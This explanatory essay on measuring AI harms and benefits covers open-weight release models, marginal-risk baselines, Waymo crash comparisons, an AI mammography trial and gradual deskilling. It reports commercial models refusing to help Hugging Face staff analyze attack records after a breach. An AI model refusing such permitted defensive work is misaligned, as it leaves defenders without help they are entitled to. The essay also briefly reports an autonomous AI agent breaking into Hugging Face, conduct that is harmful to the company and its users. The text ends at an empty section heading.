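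Three groups would use the system. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal the weights or switch to a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is cheap and easy. Defenders include many small organizations and volunteer software maintainers, who often lack the alternatives that sophisticated adversaries have.

Suppose the laboratory withholds the system. In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is

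e^(−λt)

and this is also the share of the capability that release would add for that group. After one year it is 39 percent for the adversaries and 50 percent for the defenders. Withholding therefore gives adversaries a head start whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. For opportunistic attackers λ is close to zero, so release hands them nearly the full capability.

A head start for adversaries doesn't settle whether to release. Commey ranks each policy by its social welfare:

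W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b − H) dt − I

b is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy and competition, and H is the yearly harm, which rises steeply as adversaries pull ahead of defenders. I is a one-time loss, mainly from being unable to recall published weights, and ρ is the discount rate. The table shows each policy's welfare at the illustrative values and how often it ranked best when Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, first within a reference range and then within a wider one.

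| Policy | Welfare at illustrative values | Best, reference range | Best, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages describe the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Widening those ranges alone moves controlled access from a distant third to nearly tied for first.

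The speed of adversaries, the subject of the paper's title, matters less than some other inputs. Controlled access wins 25.3 percent of cases in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds and 12.9 percent in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the highest, and falls from 31.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the benefits of openness to 6.5 percent in the highest. Commey assumed that more open policies bring larger benefits, varying the size of the gaps between policies but never their order, and calls this the most consequential structural assumption.

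The discount rate deserves as much suspicion, at least from anyone worried about slow harms. Commey fixes ρ at 0.35 a year throughout. At that rate, a harm ten years away counts for about 3 percent of the same harm today, so gradual harm has almost no weight unless the analyst adds it to I by hand.

Giving defenders the system first helps only if they put it to use before adversaries catch up. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of that is

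μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the illustrative values, and the 1.72-year window that scored best, this works out at about 72 percent. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would do hardly any better.

Nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists six missing quantities, including how long each group takes to find a substitute and how many attackers could act only after a public release. The nearest evidence is a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight systems perform comparably to closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The estimate covers only the time between release dates, and a small hospital may need far longer than a spy agency to make use of a published model.

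One incident shows restrictions hampering defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When its staff asked commercial models to analyze the attack records, the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted systems and having a vetted fallback ready.

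### Small additions to a rising baseline

Marginal risk is the harm that a system adds to what exists already, and Commey's model measures one component of it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider the idea sensible in general, partly because a difference is easier to estimate than the total risk of a rare catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one method, in which the analyst estimates each step of a harmful event, such as a cyberattack, without language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. Losing control of an AI has no such baseline. The increase should also be stated as an absolute number, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from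 sharks.

Regulators can also use marginal risk to decide where to focus their effort. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would apply the most intensive testing to open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks to those well below them.

The weakness of comparing each model with the one before is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose the yearly risk of some AI-assisted disaster was 1 in 1,000 in 2023, and each new model raises it by 10 percent. A regulator using this method sees the same small increase every time and approves every model. After twenty models the risk is 6.7 in 1,000. A regulator who used 2023 as the baseline would have seen the risk more than double by the eighth model.

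GAMAB works for trains because each generation is usually safer than the last, so comparing a new train with the latest generation tightens the standard. If each generation is more dangerous than the last, the same rule loosens the standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators set a tolerable level of total risk before they use marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses particular concern about judging each open-weight release against the last, since nobody can withdraw the earlier ones.

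*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers reporting marginal risk are inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes much the same inconsistency.

Some companies go further and compare themselves with competitors. Williams and colleagues found at least six whose safety policies, as of October 2025, could let them relax their protections if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that total risk would hardly change. For misuse, that holds only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The reasoning fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad health advice.

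Their asbestos example shows what is wrong with the argument. A worker is employed at five mines over a career, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk is naively only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is little comfort if the total is intolerable.

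Both baselines seem necessary. A comparison with what exists now estimates what one decision would change, while a comparison with a fixed year shows whether the total has become too large, even if no single decision made it so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has elements of both. Its threshold for novel biological weapons is set relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from others, and requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

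The same problem arises in fields unrelated to weapons. When one more clinic installs the region's most popular diagnostic software, the chance that a shared fault will hit every clinic at once barely changes, and this is as true for the fortieth clinic as for the fourth.

### How far to follow the side effects

Side effects can cause further side effects. Tubewells exposed people to arsenic, testing for arsenic led families to switch to other wells, and some of those wells contained more germs. An analyst could trace such effects indefinitely, so Wiener proposes continuing only while the likely improvement in the decision is worth the expense and delay of learning more.

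Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening program would save ten lives a year but has a 5 percent chance of a remote side effect that would make it cause 300 more deaths than it prevents. A reliable six-month study would save 15 lives on average, and the delay would lead to about five deaths, so the study is worth doing. If the chance were 1 percent, the study would save only three lives on average, and the hospital should go ahead without it. Running the study during a small trial would reduce the deaths from delay and could make it worth doing even then.

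The rule needs somebody to have had the suspicion first, and in 1930 nobody had it about Freon.

### Who should do the estimating

By the 1970s, US agencies were drawing very different risk estimates from the same studies of the same chemicals because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Congress sought a solution, which led to a 1983 National Research Council report, usually called the Red Book. The report made a clear distinction between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Without that distinction, officials can distort the estimate to suit a policy or present a policy choice as science.

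Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, wants the same line for AI. She compares AI to PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company later found links to birth defects and prostate cancer. It suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. AI developers likewise hold much of the evidence about their own systems, and Bogen expects some of it to stay private for years.

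Estimating a risk arguably always requires value judgments. Regulators have long assumed that any dose of radiation adds a proportional risk of cancer. Others assume a threshold below which radiation does no harm, and the choice between such models can change an estimate by orders of magnitude. In May 2025 a US executive order told the nuclear regulator to reconsider the proportional model and move to threshold limits. According to Bogen, the order cited no new evidence. She concludes that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the results. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought risk estimation hid a political fight inside technical language and gave officials a standing excuse for delay.

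Finkel (2014), in *Disinfecting Cost Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value Laden Constraints*, notes that analysts sometimes round risks below one in a million down to zero. This default can hide diffuse harm, because a risk just under that threshold would harm nearly a thousand people among a billion users.

Nader's objection is a good reason to distrust a single number, but a weaker one for dropping the separation. An estimator can publish the defaults and rerun the estimate with different ones, so the decision-maker can see how much the estimate depends on them. For an AI system, the defaults to vary would include the baseline and the period.

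The developer still has a conflict of interest, which can favor either withholding or releasing a model. Commey points out that withholding a model protects subscription revenue, while releasing one can undercut a rival. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not make a sufficiently capable model safe. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities in question, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

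Anthropic dropped the implied pause in February 2026 and began publishing regular risk reports instead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep, but they note that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework". Amodei concedes this: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

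Outside review helps, and has already produced a disagreement. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the legislation Amodei now proposes would go further and place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's.

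## Measuring the harm that AI removes

Even visible harms such as crashes and missed cancers are hard to measure when an AI system prevents them, because nobody can count a crash that didn't happen. An analyst has to estimate how many crashes there would have been without the AI and subtract the number that occurred. For driverless taxis, the result can depend heavily on that estimate. In breast screening, a randomized trial provides the estimate, but analysts still have to decide which outcomes to count.

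### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 percent. Injury crashes include any crash with a reported injury, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of fault.

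If the difference of 841 crashes is 82.12 percent of the expected number, then the expected number is 841 ÷ 0.8212, or about 1,024, and Waymo's cars had about 183. These totals work out to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Collisions between vehicles at intersections make up almost half of the difference. Human drivers would have had 404 of these, and Waymo's cars had 15.

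The 183 comes from crash reports that NHTSA requires. The 1,024 is a benchmark, which Waymo's researchers build from police records and mileage data for the same counties. They leave out freeways, then make two adjustments:

- **Reporting.** NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers therefore divide the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent.
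- **Location.** Crashes are more common in dense districts, where taxis do much of their driving, so the researchers weight each district by the miles Waymo drives there. Suppose human drivers have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown. For a fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark is five.

The comparison between self-driving taxis and human drivers can't adjust for time of day, because mileage data for human drivers come only as yearly averages. Driving late at night is riskier, so if self-driving taxis do more of it than ordinary cars, the comparison is biased against them.

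### A second estimate

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. They left the human crash counts unadjusted and removed minor incidents from the driverless counts. NHTSA's database contained 977 separate incidents from 2021 to 2024, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers read each description and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars with no driver had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles.

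Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, they had only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds.

The San Francisco result is based on only 25 crashes, so even if the human rate is exactly right, the true reduction in crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 58 percent. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the result.

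The two estimates of the human rate differ more for injury crashes. The table shows both, in injury crashes per million miles. Its last column divides the IIHS figure by 0.68, as Waymo's researchers do with theirs.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
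| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 1.87 |

After the correction, the two estimates nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times higher. Geography is probably the main reason. Teoh and colleagues used figures for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs. Waymo's taxis mostly stayed inside the city, and Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busiest districts.

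This matters because San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but about 498 of the 841 crashes avoided. If we put the corrected IIHS rate for San Francisco into Waymo's calculation, the reduction falls only from 82 to 71 percent, but the number of crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 440. The lower number is probably too low, since it comes from comparing taxis on city streets with drivers in the suburbs. Still, an analyst weighing the benefit against a hidden harm needs the number of crashes avoided, which is much less certain than the percentage.

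### What the critics say

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from several researchers. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, points out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, so there is often nobody in the car who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that the car had no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes, and they agree that this is one reason for the low injury rate. But airbags also inflate in empty cars, and Waymo had 82 percent fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. This comparison also doesn't depend on the correction for unreported crashes, which makes it the most convincing of Waymo's figures.

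Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Both studies exclude freeways from the human driving data, which partly answers his objection but also means that the 82 percent figure can't be applied to freeways.

Koopman also wants companies to restart the count after each major software update, since an update could make a safe car dangerous. Waymo combines all versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare. This now seems less of a problem for injury crashes, as the fleet drives millions of miles a week. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about 15 injury crashes in four million miles instead of three.

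Waymo's crash comparison leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that entered a freeway, tried to pass a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison covers only crashes in which something touches the taxi, because police records don't track cars that were merely nearby. The crash rate also leaves out the day in December 2025 when a power cut in San Francisco left many of the taxis stuck at intersections, because fleet-wide failures of that kind have to be measured differently.

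The measured benefit also depends on which human drivers the AI is compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens to a city's crashes, but a robotaxi ride mostly replaces a ride with a professional. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* announced a study that compared Waymo's cars with professional drivers, conducted by the advocacy group and a Hunter College research program. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis over discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* The analysis had estimated that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at one and a half times the rate of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars, based on three Waymo crashes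 in other cities. The comparison is worth making, but nobody seems to have the data for it yet.

All of this evidence concerns Waymo. Other operators don't publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's record is not evidence about theirs.

### Why deaths are hard to measure

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light, including a Waymo, and a person in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then a different car hit and killed the rider.

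Those two crashes have produced three different answers:

- Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper quotes, divided the miles by two and got one death per 64 million miles. American drivers manage about 80 million, so Waymo looks worse.
- The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that this compares different things. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death but two cars have been in a fatal crash. Human drivers go about 56 million miles per fatal crash they are involved in, so Waymo looks slightly better.
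- Koopman divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, three in one case and seven in the other. Waymo's share is then 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles, and it looks more than three times better.

Raifman's comparison is a mistake. The other two are reasonable, but neither can settle the matter with so few deaths. A fleet that has had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles could have a true rate anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 525 million.

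Koopman has said that a firm comparison will take about one billion miles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, or two billion, according to Zipper. These figures seem about right. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes half as often as human drivers, it would take roughly 1.5 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A comparison with unimpaired drivers would take even more, because they go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, as Koopman estimates in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*.

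Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths, and instead reports crashes that cause serious injury or death. Its cars had about three such crashes, against 58 expected. The count is small, but even allowing for chance, the reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent. I would bet that cars that avoid so many serious injuries also kill fewer people than human drivers do, but an analyst should record that as an inference and give it a wider range than the injury figures.

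### Breast screening

A surrogate outcome is an easily measured substitute for the harm people care about, as when researchers count injury crashes instead of deaths. Cancer screening studies rely on surrogates even more, because the deaths that screening is meant to prevent may be fifteen years away.

In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that routine or to one in which software first scored each scan for risk. In the software group, one radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest scores. This cut the reading workload by 44 percent in interim results. Randomizing solves the problem that Waymo's researchers face in San Francisco, since two groups of about 53,000 women should have nearly the same number of cancers.

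Gommers and colleagues published the main results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* Radiologists using the software caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. These percentages depend on interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening:

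| Group | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Share found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% |
| Without AI | 262 | 93 | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

The share rises with every extra cancer found, including those that would never have caused harm. If the software had found the same 338 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, the share would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4 percent. So about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if the extra detections had done no good.

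Interval cancers are a better guide, because they are cancers that screening missed and that later grew enough to notice. There were 12 percent fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had designed the trial to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and it passed. So the trial's firmest result is that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers. This is valuable where radiologists are scarce, but it is a different benefit from saving lives.

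### Overdiagnosis

Doctors found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Apart from chance, the extra 65 must be either cancers that the software helped to find early or cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery and radiation that she didn't need, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life, since neither she nor her doctor will ever know that the treatment was unnecessary.

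Overdiagnosis is a diffuse harm that researchers count as a benefit. An independent British panel estimated in 2012 that inviting 10,000 women to breast cancer screening for 20 years prevents 43 deaths from the disease and overdiagnoses 129 women. In a more extreme example, after clinics in South Korea began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from it hardly changed.

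The Swedish figures are more reassuring than that. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were still confined to the milk ducts. The worry about overdiagnosis is greatest for cancers of this kind, but about half of the 23 were high-grade, which is more dangerous. But some small invasive cancers are harmless too, so these figures don't show how many of the 76 women benefited.

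Following both groups for longer would help to show whether the extra cancers were harmless. If the software found cancers early, the group screened without AI should catch up as the same cancers appear at later screenings, but if many of the extra cancers were harmless, the gap in the number found should remain. This test works only while the comparison group is still screened without AI, because the software would find harmless cancers in those women as well.

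### What would show that lives are saved

The most direct evidence would be fewer deaths from breast cancer in the AI group after ten or more years, but the trial is too small to provide it. If one in ten of the 355 women diagnosed without AI died of the disease within a decade, and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, there would be about 35 deaths without AI and 32 with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 43 times as many women, or 4.5 million.

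No one is likely to run that trial, so the realistic evidence is a series of surrogate outcomes, each closer to mortality than the last: more cancers found at screening, then fewer interval cancers, then fewer advanced cancers over several rounds. Even a drop in advanced cancers can mislead. In a British trial of ovarian cancer screening with more than 200,000 women, one method found more cancers at the earliest stage and reduced the number at the most advanced stage, but by 2021 it had not significantly reduced deaths.

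### Checking a claimed benefit

A reader given a figure for the harm that an AI system removes can first ask who besides the developer has the data. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. Waymo does better because outsiders can download its crash and mileage data, but the national crash reporting system still falls short. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the crash reports needed time-consuming cleanup before they could be compared with police records. Teoh and colleagues consider sorting the reports by hand unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want NHTSA to require mileage data from every company.

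A benefit measured in a laboratory may also disappear in practice. Software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms spread through American clinics in the 2000s after promising tests. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found that radiologists were no more accurate with the software than without it. The Swedish trial is valuable largely because it took place in ordinary screening clinics, but it used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It also compared AI with two readers, whereas in the United States one radiologist usually reads each scan, so the gain there could be larger or smaller.

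The further a surrogate measure is from the real outcome, the less it should be trusted. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a randomized trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo. By comparison, serious injuries on the road are a close surrogate for deaths, while detected cancers are a more distant surrogate for lives saved.

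The last thing to check is who benefits. Of the 841 crashes counted as Waymo's benefit, about 179 are crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so about a fifth of the benefit involves people who never paid for a ride. With mammograms, who benefits depends on how hospitals use the radiologists' freed time. Patients gain if a hospital uses it to shorten the wait for a biopsy. If the hospital employs fewer radiologists instead, it keeps the savings, and the remaining radiologists get less practice at reading scans without help.

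## Detecting harms that build up gradually

If a radiologist slowly gets worse at reading scans without AI, there is no single incident for anyone to report, so analysts have to look for gradual harm.

Standard tests of AI systems mostly do not measure harms that build up gradually. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking whether AI systems meet ethical principles. About 57 percent assess the model and 43 percent assess its output, with some counted under both. Only a quarter assess how people interact with the system.

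### Five ways harm can accumulate

People lose skills they stop using. When software does part of a task well, a person hands that part over and gets less practice. After some months the person does it worse unaided, which is a reason to hand over more. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, while the total wears the skill away. Beginners may never gain the skill. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), programmers randomly assigned AI help with an unfamiliar code library showed less mastery of it afterward. A beginner's failure to learn is harder to notice than an expert's decline, because beginners have no earlier score to compare with.

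People also take more risk when they feel protected. A driver whose car steers itself glances at a phone, nothing bad happens, and the glances get longer. Eventually the driver is watching the road too little to catch the software's rare mistakes. In a 2020 study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a small group of volunteers drove cars with automatic lane-centering for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start.

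A shared resource can shrink because AI users stop contributing to it. Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and the answers helped others who later searched for the same problem. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a quicker answer, but one that others can't find later. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

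Entry-level jobs are a shared resource, since a firm that trains beginners produces experienced workers whom other firms later hire. If every firm gives the beginners' work to AI, each saves money now, but all of them may be short of experts in ten years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after the pandemic in the same years.

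Ideas can grow alike when many people take suggestions from the same system. Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more. Someone who read only one of them would see the improvement and miss the loss. (Identical systems can also fail together through shared faults, but that harm arrives suddenly.)

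Finally, institutions may stop needing human consent or judgment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call "gradual disempowerment." They argue that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, each replacement makes sense to the institution that makes it, and institutions that hold back lose out to competitors. People can still vote and shop, but institutions have less reason to respond, and those with the most economic power can push for laws that permit further replacement. Nobody has to intend this result. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly describe a wider group of "systemic" risks that can arise without any AI system behaving badly.

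Documented examples exist only for the early steps of this process. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used an automated system, much simpler than today's AI, to decide who had committed unemployment fraud, often without an official reviewing the case. The state later rechecked about 22,000 of those decisions and found 93 percent wrong. Residents could still sue and complain, though, and the state had to answer them.

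People disagree mainly over whether they would keep their influence once institutions no longer needed their work. Retired people do little paid work but have plenty of influence because they vote and own property. On the other hand, governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes, although political scientists dispute how strong that pattern is. An analyst could at least track the share of an agency's decisions that a person reviews, how often the reviewer changes the outcome, and how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages.

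### Taking the AI away

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma." Officials who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. For skill loss, a withdrawal test can shorten the wait. Researchers let people use an AI system for a while, take it away, and test what they can do without it. They also need to know how those people would have done if they had never used the AI, or how similar people who never used it do on the same test.

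The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software ran automatically on some days and was off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 examinations with the software in place, to give doctors time to get used to it.

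The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their results changed as follows:

| Period | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the decline. A trial that compared days with and without the software would show it raising the adenoma detection rate by 3 percentage points. But even with the software, the doctors' rate was 3 percentage points lower than in the months before it arrived, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomized trials may really be a decline in the comparison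 group.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several objections from critics. The patients before and after were different, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and 19 doctors is a small group. The number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced adenomas also did not fall significantly. But adenomas per examination did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, the same proportion as the main result. That fall only narrowly missed significance, so it is weak support for skill loss and hardly evidence against it. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination. This is more reassuring, though the doctors found only about 90 of them across both periods.

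A more serious problem is that the doctors got busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might well find fewer adenomas even without the software.

### A test in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a cleaner withdrawal test and found no loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across, which is quicker to record than adenomas because a laboratory has to confirm those.

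| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after removal as before. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed in any phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of when they tested the doctors. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the Polish effect may fade once the software is gone. It might then be a lapse of attention by doctors used to seeing the growths marked for them, more like the drivers' inattention than a forgotten skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since they did no better with it, so giving it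 up did not affect them.

The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out some harm. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. On average, about 17 months passed between the less experienced group's first and last phases. They might have been expected to improve in that time, so an unchanged score could mean they missed out on some learning.

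The same difficulty affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after they began using the software. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but ordinary learning over three years could hide a good deal of skill loss. A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. The drop in that study is probably too large to be chance, but AI is one of at least two plausible causes, and nothing so far suggests that the drop is permanent. A better study would randomly assign doctors, instead of days, to have the software or not for a year and then test everyone without it.

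### School mathematics

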